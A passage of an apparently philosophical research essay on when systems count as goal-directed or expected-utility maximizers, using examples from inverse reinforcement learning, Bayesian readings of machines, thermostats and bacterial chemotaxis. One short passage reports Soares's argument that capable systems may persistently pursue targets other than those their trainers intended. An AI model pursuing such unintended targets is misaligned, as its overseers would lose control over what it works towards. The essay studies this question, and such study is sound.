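In his last version, Nagel ignores any balance that the system itself brings about. For example, a steam engine's governor controls the engine's speed only while it is connected to the engine. Bedau replies that a marble also stops returning to the centre if someone shatters its bowl, so the marble meets Nagel's condition too. He concludes that no purely descriptive condition will work, because having a goal involves value.

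Bedau's examples are convincing against Nagel, but changing the consequences distinguishes the marble from the robot quite well. If someone digs a deeper hole on the other side of a ridge, the marble stays in its shallower one, so it fails to maximize depth. Saying that the marble's goal is only to roll downhill at each moment would fit its behaviour, but this just restates how marbles move and would have no advantage on a compression test.

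#### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares suggests a similar standard for AI, on which a system wants something "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps reorienting towards the same target whatever obstacles it meets. He makes no claim about what happens inside the system. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

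Soares argues that a system which succeeds at long tasks in a large and surprising world must have something like this tendency, because a system that abandoned its target after each setback would rarely finish. The target needn't be the one its trainers intended. The argument is plausible as an account of why such systems reach their targets, but it doesn't establish that they maximize expected utility. A robot that always gets to its charger by a needlessly long route passes Soares's test but fails a Pareto test for time and battery charge.

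#### How small is small?

Flint's definition requires the target to be small compared with the basin, but its relative size depends on how the observer describes the system. For example, heat spreads through a metal bar until the whole bar has the same temperature. If we describe the bar by its pattern of temperatures, the uniform pattern is a tiny target among countless others. But nearly all the ways to distribute the energy among the atoms look uniform, so the target is almost as large as the basin when we count those instead. Flint uses this second way of counting to argue that a universe drifting towards maximum disorder is at most a very weak optimizing system.

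One reader of Flint's essay pointed out that an observer can also enlarge the basin artificially. Suppose we add a thousand memory cells to a program and have it reset them all to zero at every step. The cells could start with any values, so the basin grows enormously while the target stays the same size. By this measure, the program is now a far more powerful optimizer.

We could instead call a target small if it would be improbable without the system, or if the system acted at random. We can't use the target's actual probability, because a target that the system reliably reaches is very probable. The observer then has to specify another counterfactual, and it isn't always clear what the world would be like without the system.

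A target set also doesn't suit goals with no end point, such as travelling as fast as possible. Several readers proposed replacing it with a utility function that the system tends to increase. Flint worried that this would bring back the triviality objection, since some ranking of configurations will fit any change. Richard Ngo doubted that the new definition would fit everything. If someone lifts a rock out of a box in an otherwise empty universe, the rock does nothing, so only a constant utility seems to describe it. It is much harder to invent a fixed ranking afterwards that explains how a system recovers from many different disturbances than one that explains a single path.

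### Using several environments to identify the utility

If one utility function has to explain a system's behaviour in several environments, each new environment can rule out some candidates. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how far this can narrow the candidates. They assume that an agent behaves optimally, that each state has a fixed reward, and that the experimenter can change where the agent's actions lead. In each environment, the agent's policy gives linear inequalities on the rewards, which require every action it takes to be at least as good as the alternatives. The true rewards must satisfy the inequalities from all the environments.

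In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square labelled x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, so the experimenter learns something about how much it values y relative to x.

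An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state can find an agent's rewards using few environments. They first have the agent choose between pairs of states, keeping the preferred state from each pair until only the best is left. They find the worst state in a similar way. For every other state, they then offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent considers the gamble as good as staying. This is how von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility, except that here the experimenter offers the gambles by altering the environment. Each environment can offer a whole round of these choices at once, so for 100 states, about 24 environments are enough to find every reward to within a thousandth of the range from worst to best.

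Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh simulated a 10-by-10 maze in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried. They propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier methods relied on a fixed environment, and that the problem of identifying rewards remains even when a person and a machine act together in a single environment.

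Observing a system in more environments can never rule out a constant reward or determine the zero point and units of the rewards. Amin and Singh regard both limits as superficial. That seems fair if the agent is known to be a maximizer and the aim is to identify its rewards. But an observer testing whether a system is a maximizer has to exclude constant rewards from the start. The system then fails if no non-constant reward function satisfies all the inequalities, as happens with the mouse that presses lever A under both wirings.

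The method still can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour in every environment the experimenter tries, and it assumes that the agent knows each new environment. If a mouse ignores a new shortcut to the cheese, it may not want the cheese very much, or it may not have discovered the shortcut.

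## Internal states that can be read as beliefs

An observer who could look inside the mouse might find a state that changes when the mouse discovers the shortcut. To treat that state as a belief, the observer needs a rule that matches states with beliefs and fits the way the states change. Biehl and Virgo define when such a rule exists.

For a machine whose output depends only on its internal state, the observer proposes a POMDP set in an imagined world. The observer also proposes an interpretation map, which gives each internal state a probability distribution over the POMDP's hidden states. The machine counts as solving the POMDP if it meets two conditions:

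- Whenever an input can move the machine from one internal state to another, Bayes's rule turns the belief for the old state into the belief for the new one.
- In every internal state, the machine's output is the action that an optimal policy would choose given the belief for that state.

The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist physically, and the machine never observes the rewards.

### A mouse with two internal states

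Suppose that on each trial, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, whatever happened before. A light then comes on at one side, and 75 per cent of the time it is the side with the cheese. A left light puts the mouse into state L and a right light puts it into state R, whichever state it was in before. The mouse goes left in L and right in R.

The observer reads L as a 75 per cent belief that the cheese is on the left, and R as the same belief about the right. Before the light comes on, the probability that the cheese and the light will both be on the left is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and the probability of a left light is 0.5. Dividing 0.375 by 0.5 gives 0.75, which matches the belief assigned to L. If finding the cheese gives a reward of 1, going left in L has an expected reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for going right. The same calculations work for R, so the mouse meets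 both conditions.

Suppose the observer instead proposes that the cheese stays on one side throughout. One left light should still produce a 75 per cent belief that the cheese is on the left, but a second should raise it to 90 per cent. The mouse is in state L both times, and the observer can assign only one belief to L, so this reading fails. The reading would work for a mouse with a counter that goes up by 1 after a left light and down by 1 after a right one. If the counter shows k, the odds that the cheese is on the left are 3ᵏ to 1.

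Biehl and Virgo's own example, adapted from work by Sondik in 1978, also has two hidden states, but its internal state can be any number from 0 to 1. The observer reads this number as the probability of one of the hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. At 0.1, for instance, it takes the first action and then moves to about 0.23 or 0.64, depending on the input, as Bayes's rule requires. (The figures they list as rewards have to be read as costs for this policy to be optimal.)

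The criterion tests only whether beliefs are consistent, so a system can pass with false beliefs. The mouse passes even in a cellar where the lights are random and there is no cheese. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently read as believing that it is influencing the world.

### Many readings of one machine

The condition on beliefs comes from an earlier paper, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), about systems that learn but don't act. One of its example machines keeps separate counts of two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. An observer can read the machine as estimating the bias of a coin that might have any bias, or as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. If the machine started out neutral, then after 8 heads and 5 tails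 it assigns heads on the next toss a probability of 60 per cent on the first reading and 73 per cent on the second. Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could favour one.

Adding actions doesn't make the reading unique. The mouse with two states could believe that the light is wrong 75 per cent of the time and want to avoid the cheese. Its beliefs would still follow Bayes's rule, and every move would still be optimal.

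The definition also allows a machine to move to any state after an input it supposedly considers impossible, because Bayes's rule divides by the input's probability and is undefined when that probability is zero. An observer can therefore explain away a transition that doesn't fit the interpretation by saying that the machine was certain the input would never come. Virgo and colleagues suggest stricter definitions, such as one that requires beliefs to remain meaningful even after an "impossible" input.

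An observer who can freely choose the imagined world and the rewards can find a reading for any deterministic machine with finitely many inputs. The imagined world has one hidden state for each internal state of the machine. It produces inputs at random, and each input changes the world exactly as it changes the machine. The machine is read as always certain of the hidden state, and the rewards favor whatever it outputs, as in Shah's construction. Both conditions then hold, much as every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some environment and goal. McGregor and colleagues call the conditions for a consistent Bayesian reading "relatively weak", which seems right. For a more informative result, the observer has to decide beforehand what the hidden states represent, such as locations of cheese.

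The conditions are much stricter for machines that behave randomly. Virgo and colleagues show that, when there are finitely many states and inputs, the conditions depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If every input can take the machine from any state to any other, all its states must have the same belief. So if the mouse misreads the light once in a million trials and enters the wrong state, L and R must have the same belief. The mouse goes left in one and right in the other, so it fails Biehl and Virgo's definition, which allows only one action for each belief.

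That is too strict for animals, whose internal workings are usually noisy. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that requiring exact Bayesian updating excludes approximate inference. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate updating but don't give them.

### Updating on not having succeeded

McGregor and colleagues attribute beliefs to a policy without looking inside the system, but they also ask whether those beliefs stay consistent over time. Under their modified form of Bayesian updating, an optimal policy stays optimal for the updated belief. The observer takes into account what the system did and sensed, and also assumes that success, which the system never sees and needs only once, hasn't occurred yet, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering, because the goal affects how the belief changes. (Filtering means tracking a hidden state by repeated Bayesian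 updating.)

Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the first step and entering environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y without having succeeded. Action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y, but the system can't tell which environment it is in. Taking B raises the overall chance of success to 100 per cent, while taking A leaves it at 90 per cent, because a system in X has already succeeded and a second success adds nothing. So although ordinary updating gives X a probability of 90 per cent, which seems to favour A, the system should act as though it were certainly in Y. That is what it would believe after updating on not having succeeded.

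In another of their examples, the environment rewards a system for outputting 0 until its first success and for outputting 1 afterwards. Always outputting 0 is optimal at the start. After one step, an ordinary update would give this policy a 13/16 chance of success from then on, compared with 15/16 for always outputting 1. An observer who updated this way would wrongly conclude that the system should change its behaviour.

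Ordinary updating does work if the observer redescribes the environment so that success can occur only once. A system that thinks it is 90 per cent likely to be in X will then still take action B, because it has nothing more to gain in X. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a redescription is always available and never changes a policy's chance of success. The unusual update therefore comes from how the observer describes the goal and doesn't require the system to do anything unusual.

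### When memory runs out

Value-laden filtering can fail for a system with limited memory. After the absent-minded driver passes the first exit, the updated belief is that the next exit is the right one. The best policy for that belief is to turn, but the driver remembers nothing and so still tosses a coin.

McGregor and colleagues describe a deterministic system to show that randomness isn't the cause. The system has to give a start signal and then keep repeating whichever number, from 1 to n, it has just seen. If it has only n memory states, it must use one for the start signal, so its best strategy is to leave one number unrepeated. After the first step, the updated belief no longer includes any need for a start signal, but the system gives the signal again every time that number comes up.

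The updating rule is guaranteed to work if the system can combine any two policies it can follow, by following one until a particular sequence of events occurs and then switching to the other. Switching may require memory of whether the sequence has occurred. Every physical system has limited memory, so requiring beliefs to update in this way could exclude some systems that do as well as their memory allows.

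### The lookup table

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that stores every possible hour-long conversation in which its replies are sensible. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that matches the current one so far and gives the next line. It could talk like an ordinary person for an hour, but Block thinks it has no intelligence at all.

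Block doesn't think every difference in processing matters. He says that if we met Martians who talked and traded with us but whose minds worked on quite different principles, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent.

The mouse whose cheese stays on one side would make the same moves if we replaced its counter with a lookup table. The counter needs 41 states to keep track of 20 lights. The lookup table is a book with a separate page for every possible sequence of up to 20 lights, or about two million pages. Each page gives a move and the page to turn to after the next light.

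Both mice meet Biehl and Virgo's criterion. The observer can match each page with the belief that Bayes's rule gives for the sequence of lights leading to it. These beliefs change correctly from page to page, and each move is optimal given them. The observer can get the counter's beliefs from one short formula, but if the pages are in random order, they have to trace the sequence leading to each page and then calculate the belief. Requiring the interpretation map to be short would distinguish the two mice, but it would bring back the problem of choosing a language in which to measure length.

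Behaviourists deny that the machine's use of a lookup table should affect whether we judge it intelligent. Block quotes Michael Dummett's view that we could be as justified in crediting a robot with knowledge of a language as in crediting a human speaker, even if the robot's internal mechanisms were entirely different. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

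In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a more elaborate case, in which a computer full of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. At each moment the computer looks up the state of the body's senses in the open spreadsheet, sends the listed signals to the muscles and opens the next spreadsheet. Pelczar argues that a system's cognitive properties depend only on how its outputs depend on its inputs, and that this system would therefore have the same beliefs as the original person.

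One reply is that internal structure helps predict what a system will do in new situations. After a twenty-first light, the mouse with the counter works as before, but the other has run out of pages. A misprint on one page affects only the sequences of lights that lead to it, whereas a counter that slips by one will distort every later belief. McGregor and colleagues also suggest that explaining a system's delays and errors requires an account of how it processes information. Their framework can't represent someone who believes that a jar contains seven biscuits but doesn't believe that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, since both describe the same state of the jar.

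A behaviourist can correctly reply that running out of pages is itself a difference in behaviour. The example therefore shows that the interior is evidence about behaviour nobody has observed yet, not that it matters for its own sake. If the claim is only that the two mice behave as if they maximize expected utility over 20 lights, it applies equally to both. Anyone who wants to extend the claim to longer sequences, or to say that the mouse actually computes expected utilities, needs to know which mouse they have.

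### Beliefs tied to the real surroundings

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also treats a system's internal states as encoding beliefs about the outside world. According to McGregor and colleagues, work on the principle tends to look for a single privileged belief for each internal state, whereas they allow many. In its original form, the theory derives the system's model of the world from its actual environment. It also assumes that the system and its surroundings have settled into a stable long-run probability distribution, and that the beliefs come from approximate inference.

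This rules out the reading in which the imagined world is a copy of the machine, but it also makes some mistakes impossible to describe. Levine's delivery drone has a mislabelled map, so its model of the world is false in a way that a model derived from the real world can't be. Biehl and Virgo therefore keep the model separate from the real world.

As a compromise, Virgo and colleagues suggest allowing many readings but preferring the one whose model best matches the real environment. If the lights point to the cheese 75 per cent of the time, this rule implies that the mouse wants cheese. But if someone rewired the lights to point away from the cheese, the rule would imply that the mouse now wanted to avoid it, although nothing inside the mouse had changed. The observer would do better to compare each model with the environment in which the mouse learned to follow the lights.

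Control theory also links internal states to real surroundings. According to its internal model principle, under certain assumptions, a controller that keeps a system on target despite some disturbance must contain a model of whatever causes the disturbance. For example, a heater that exactly cancels a draught arriving every second hour would need internal states that alternate in step with the draught. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, prove that any controller with such a model also has a consistent Bayesian reading, although its beliefs specify only which hidden states are possible, not how probable they are. They consider one of the principle's standard assumptions hard to justify. The reading is also very simple, because the beliefs change over time but never depend on the input. Once the heater is in step with the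 draught, it could keep the right beliefs without learning anything from its sensor.

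## Thermostats

A heater that cancels a regular draught needs internal states that change in step with the draught, but an ordinary on-off thermostat needs much less. Suppose the set point, the temperature someone wants, is 20 degrees. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room cools to 19.5 degrees and off when it warms to 20.5, and in between it leaves the heat as it is. Engineers call this range the dead band. Without it, the heater would keep switching on and off whenever the room was close to 20 degrees.

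### Three beliefs and a goal

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat with a two-degree dead band and ascribes three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. Its only goal is that the room should be OK. McCarthy ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and said he defended them partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as would account for a system's behaviour, so he ascribed none to a stone. He gave less weight to complexity, and found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars even though they are more complex than thermostats.

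Dennett was willing, for the sake of argument, to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including one about whether the boiler is on. He then said that this was too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that something or other is too high or too low.

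Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, rejected McCarthy's claim. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he gave no argument for this, but added that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere and AI researchers couldn't explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

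McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he ascribed beliefs only to machinery best described that way. For example, one can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he had already objected to setting the standard too high, comparing this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful.

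Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, supports Dennett's general approach but denies that it applies to thermostats. Under his "unity condition", we can explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal may get food in many ways and in response to many signs, and only the food connects them, whereas one simple rule about temperature covers everything a thermostat does. AI researchers and philosophers still disagree. McGregor and colleagues cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook as counting even simple feedback systems as agents, and Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas as holding that thermostats behave like agents in some ways but are not agents.

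Most of these writers argue about whether a thermostat really has beliefs or is an agent. Even if Searle is right that it has no beliefs, it might still behave as if it maximized expected utility.

### The price of a heating cycle

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result. Suppose the temperature rises at r degrees per hour when the heat is on and falls at the same rate when it is off, moving back and forth between h degrees above the set point and h below. The room spends equal time at every temperature in this range, so the mean squared error is h²/3. A full heating cycle covers 4h degrees, which makes r/(4h) cycles per hour. If each cycle costs c in wear on the heater, the total cost per hour is

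h²/3 + cr/(4h).

A wide band makes the room less comfortable, and a narrow one wears out the heater. The cost is lowest when its derivative, 2h/3 − cr/(4h²), is zero, which gives

h³ = 3cr/8.

An observer can also use this formula to work out c from the band. If r is 2 and h is 0.5, then c is 1/6, so an extra cycle is as bad as being one degree off for ten minutes. Other bands in the same room imply other prices:

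| h | Mean squared error | Cycles per hour | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 2 | 1/48 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1 (McCarthy's thermostat) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 4/3 |

Every temperature band is optimal for some weighting of temperature error against on-off cycles, so a single setting is no evidence that a thermostat maximizes anything. A narrower band always has less error but more cycles, so no band dominates another and a Pareto test on these two quantities doesn't help either.

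If someone moves the thermostat to a smaller room, where the temperature changes twice as fast, a maximizer with the same c would widen h to about 0.63. An ordinary thermostat keeps h at 0.5, so its loss is 0.417 per hour, 5 per cent above the minimum of 0.397. To call 0.5 optimal in the new room, the observer would have to reduce c from 1/6 to 1/12, although the heater is the same.

The thermostat also fails a Pareto test that covers both rooms. If it spends half its time in each, its average squared error is 0.083 and it averages 1.5 cycles per hour. With h at 0.44 in the first room and 0.54 in the second, both figures would be lower, at 0.081 and 1.49. The differences are small, so an observer who allows a margin for error might still call the thermostat an approximate maximizer.

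A defender could say that the thermostat maximizes expected utility perfectly but believes it is still in the old room. It has no clock, so it can't detect that the temperature is changing faster. This interpretation is consistent, but it requires a belief that no evidence available to the thermostat could change.

### Outcomes, predictions and description length

If the observer decides beforehand that utility depends only on how close the room is to 20 degrees, the thermostat fails. At 19.7 degrees with the room cooling, it leaves the heat off, although turning it on would bring the room closer to 20. The thermostat passes if the goal is McCarthy's, with every temperature in the dead band equally good, but that goal is just taken from the thermostat's own settings. Even then, it passes only if the heater responds instantly. If the radiator takes five minutes to warm up, the first room cools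 to about 19.33 degrees before it recovers, and a maximizer would have turned the heat on sooner.

McCarthy's goal doesn't predict much, either. The first room takes 30 minutes to cross the dead band, and for most of that time it would stay OK for the next minute whether the heat was on or off. The goal therefore predicts the heater's setting only near the edges of the band. A goal that includes a penalty for each cycle predicts the setting throughout, but so does the switching rule. The thermostat therefore passes a test that requires a goal to predict better than random guessing, but fails one that requires it to predict better than the rule. Dennett similarly called the intentional interpretation of a thermostat a handy crutch that engineers can do without.

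Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat may be more useful to people who don't know the rule it follows. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Both guesses were wrong, since the cause was a stuck valve, but they were sensible things to check, and a person could think of them without knowing the wiring. McCarthy accepted that repairmen use other methods.

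Orseau and colleagues considered the thermostat a borderline case under the compression criterion, but the goal they gave it, "make sure the temperature is close to the command", doesn't specify a dead band. An observer who wants to derive the thermostat's actual behaviour has to state the set point, the price c and the rate r that the thermostat supposedly believes in, and then add a procedure for finding the best band. The switching rule is shorter because it needs only the set point and h, so the thermostat fails the compression criterion.

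McCarthy correctly noted that the beliefs he ascribed stay much the same across all possible thermostats while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary, but the switching rule stays the same too. Ascribing a goal would shorten the description if a manufacturer sold thousands of thermostats with bands suited to their rooms, because a single value of c could then replace a long list of bands.

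### An open window and a cooler

Thermostats do best on tests that disturb the room. Suppose the heater adds 4 degrees per hour and the room normally loses 2, so the room warms at 2 degrees per hour with the heater on and cools at 2 with it off. Opening a window raises the loss to 3. The room now warms at 1 degree per hour and cools at 3, so the heater runs for 60 minutes in every 80 instead of 30 in every 60, and the room stays within the same temperature range. The thermostat passes this test unless the loss exceeds 4 degrees per hour, in which case the room keeps cooling with the heater on.

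This shows that the thermostat keeps the room near a target, but not that it does so at the lowest cost. When the two rates differ, the cost formula still holds if r is their harmonic mean, which is 1.5 with the window open. The best h for the original price is then about 0.45, but the thermostat's h stays at 0.5.

A thermostat clearly fails when its actions have different consequences, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of replacing the heater with a cooler. Once the cooler comes on at 19.5 degrees, the room never reaches 20.5, so the cooler never stops. No non-constant utility function of temperature alone makes the same switching rule optimal with both the heater and the cooler.

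McCarthy considered what happens if someone cuts the wires to the furnace. He would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so could help whoever has to fix it. That seems a reasonable description of what the thermostat's state indicates. But it keeps calling for heat that never comes, so its calls don't depend on what they achieve.

### What its states could stand for

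McCarthy's three beliefs satisfy Biehl and Virgo's definition, which requires consistent beliefs and optimal outputs. An observer can treat the thermostat as a machine with three states, one for each kind of temperature reading, and three outputs: a message to turn the heat on, a message to turn it off, and no message. In an imagined world where the thermometer is always right, each reading justifies certainty in the matching belief. Both conditions then hold if the output in each state is the one most likely to make or keep the room OK.

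The thermostat therefore passes, but so would Dennett's water tank controller, whose states are the same but could represent the water level. The result also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If the system includes the heater's switch, it needs separate states for "OK with the heat on" and "OK with the heat off", because its output differs between them. Dennett's list of beliefs, unlike McCarthy's, includes beliefs about the boiler, so the two lists suit different boundaries.

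A faulty thermostat that occasionally stays in "OK" after a low reading would fail the exact definition for the same reason as the mouse that occasionally misreads the light.

### A controller that learns about the house

Suppose a controller times how long the room takes to cross the dead band, estimates r from this and sets h by the cost formula. In the smaller room, the first crossing takes 15 minutes instead of 30, so the controller doubles its estimate of r and widens h to 0.63. An observer who doesn't know c can still test whether the controller follows the formula, because doubling r should multiply h by the cube root of 2, about 1.26, whatever c is. The observer can also change the stored estimate of r from 2 to 4. This should widen h to 0.63 even though the room hasn't changed, which would be good evidence that the stored number works as a belief about the room.

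This controller would pass the two-room test that the ordinary thermostat failed. It might still fail a compression test, because "set h to 0.4 times the cube root of the rate" is also a short rule. It would leave a cooler running forever unless it learned the direction of the temperature change as well as its speed.

McCarthy wanted a system that had more information about the thermal state of his house and about its own condition. When the valve stuck, his household turned off the whole system until the house had cooled, then let both floors warm up together. The existing system could physically have done this, but it had no information that the valve had failed to shut off the water. A controller that detected the failure and found this solution would pursue the same goal in a different way.

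Dennett imagined an enriched thermostat that can see people shivering, infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is told that it is in Winnipeg in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. This machine would be much harder to reuse to control a train. No single rule about a thermometer reading would cover its behaviour, so it would begin to meet Bennett's condition. A description of its goal could well be shorter than a list of everything it does to keep the room warm.

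## Bacterial chemotaxis

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards certain sugars and amino acids, an example of chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals. It compares the concentration around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and tends to swim for longer before turning if the concentration is rising. It has no target concentration comparable to the set point that someone chooses for a thermostat. Biologists have identified the proteins responsible for chemotaxis in *E. coli*, so it should be possible to check the claim that the cell maximizes expected utility, if that claim has any content.

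### How a cell climbs a gradient

*E. coli* alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight, and tumbles, which turn it in a largely random new direction. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces a 1972 track of a cell that made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21 micrometres per second.

*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Hazelbauer, 2012) describes how a bacterium's surroundings affect its tumbling. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind particular chemicals, such as serine or aspartate, and control an enzyme called CheA, which passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. When CheY carries a phosphate, it binds to the motors that turn the cell's flagella (the filaments it swims with) and makes them rotate clockwise, which causes a tumble. Another protein, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so the cell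 tumbles less often.

Two more enzymes, CheR and CheB, add methyl groups to the receptors and remove them, which gradually returns CheA to its usual activity. Without this adjustment, the cell would rarely tumble wherever attractant was plentiful, whichever way it was going. Binding affects CheA almost at once, but methylation takes seconds to adjust. The number of methyl groups therefore reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, and CheA's activity depends on the difference between that concentration and the current one. Hazelbauer puts the lag at about 4 seconds. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured an adaptation time of about 10 seconds for one attractant.

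Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres per second in a gradient where the concentration rises by 0.04 per cent per micrometre. After it swims straight up the gradient for a second, the concentration is 0.8 per cent higher. The methylation still matches the earlier concentration, so CheA is slightly less active than usual and a tumble is slightly less likely. For simplicity, suppose the cell can only swim up or down, with equal probability after each tumble, and that its runs last 1.2 seconds on average going up and 1 second going down. One run each way takes it 24 micrometres up and 20 down, a gain of 4 micrometres in 2.2 seconds, or about 1.8 micrometres per second. Mattingly and colleagues measured about 1.7 micrometres per second in a gradient this steep. At that speed the cell needs nearly ten minutes to climb a millimetre, and it swims more than a centimetre in that time.

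### Bacteria and bubbles

Wentworth had told Shah that a theorem about food and energy could imply something substantive, and possibly false, about how *E. coli* swims. He makes a stronger prediction in his essay *Embedded Agency*, where he expects the cell's information processing to approximate Bayesian reasoning, and its decisions to approximately maximize an expected utility that approximates fitness in its ancestors' environment. If so, someone with a complete physical model of the cell should be able to work out its beliefs and utility function.

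Ngo objected that this use of "approximates" was "so loose as to be deeply misleading". Wentworth replied that Ngo's doubts about coherence come from treating the agent as a black box. Once we know the internal workings, we can look at what a system computes to check whether it prefers to travel in circles.

Another sceptic has conjectured that a bacterium swimming towards sugar isn't qualitatively different from a vapour bubble "maximizing" its volume in a pot of boiling water. Some evidence against this is that bubbles rise whether or not rising makes them bigger. Before all the water is hot, bubbles that form on the base rise into cooler water and collapse. Volume is therefore a poor candidate for what they maximize. A bacterium's direction, however, depends on where the attractant is. If an experimenter moves the source to the other side, the cell will drift that way instead.

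Biologists can also disable a bacterium's steering without stopping it from swimming. In 1967 John Armstrong, Adler and Margaret Dahl reported 40 mutants of *E. coli* that swam but no longer gathered where the nutrients were. The one they studied most closely grew at a normal rate. The mutants show only that the bacterium has a control mechanism that can be disabled separately, which a bubble lacks but a thermostat also has.

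### Food that the cell ignores

Experiments that the biochemist Julius Adler published in 1969, in a paper Lecuit reproduces, suggest that food is the wrong choice for an observer who has to fix the outcome in advance, even though it might be the natural one. Adler put a capillary tube containing a chemical into a suspension of bacteria, waited an hour, and counted the bacteria inside the tube by growing them into colonies.

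Some nutrients attracted hardly any bacteria. *E. coli* can live on glycerol alone, but glycerol didn't attract it. Serine attracted the cells strongly, but pyruvate, which they make from serine and use readily, didn't attract them at all. Other chemicals attracted cells that couldn't use them. A mutant strain that had lost all three genes it needed to metabolize galactose still swam strongly towards it. Adler concluded that the cells detect the attractants themselves, not the energy they get from them.

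The galactose mutant provides a nearly ideal test of whether behaviour changes when its consequences change, because the deletion removes the benefit of reaching galactose but leaves sensing and swimming intact. Climbing a galactose gradient would not increase the cell's utility if that utility were the energy it gets from food, but it would if utility were the amount of attractant at its receptors.

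A defender of the food hypothesis could say that the mutant falsely believes galactose is useful, and that normal cells don't know about glycerol because they have no receptor for it. The false belief would have the kind of explanation Dennett asked for, since the mutant's ancestors could use galactose. But nothing in the mutant's lifetime would correct it. It is simpler to say that the cell tracks attractants, which were usually worth reaching.

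Later experiments complicate Adler's conclusion. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) cites observations of *E. coli* swimming towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those Adler tested, and evidence that its attraction to proline, succinate and oxygen depends on metabolism. Biologists call this energy taxis, because the cell's own energy production affects its swimming. So *E. coli* probably tracks both particular chemicals and its energy supply.

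Metabolism is the main influence on chemotaxis in another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*. Chemicals that resemble its attractants but that it can't metabolize don't attract it, and if an experimenter blocks the metabolism of one attractant, the cells stop responding to that attractant but still respond to others. An observer who fixes energy as the outcome will therefore find that *A. brasilense* does much better than *E. coli*. This result is informative and could have been false, as Wentworth wanted.

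### Climbing quickly or staying at the top

Several groups have calculated how a bacterium ought to respond to attractants and compared this with its actual response. In experiments, a brief pulse of attractant makes cells less likely to tumble for a moment, and then more likely to tumble for a longer period. In *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior*, Clark and Grant (2005) asked what this pattern is good for.

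They gave each possible response two scores, one for how fast cells climb the gradient when they are far from any boundary, and one for how strongly they gather near the peak after a long time. The two scores conflict. When two cells pass each other at the same point, one going up and the other down, the cell going down has recently been where there was more attractant. If past attractant always makes tumbling less likely, this cell is less likely to turn round than the cell going up, and cells end up collecting at the bottom.

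| Response to a pulse | Climbing score | Gathering score |
|---|---|---|
| Best for climbing: fewer tumbles, with an effect that fades steadily | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Best for gathering: more tumbles, after a delay | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Compromise: fewer tumbles at first, then more | 0.5 | 0.05 |

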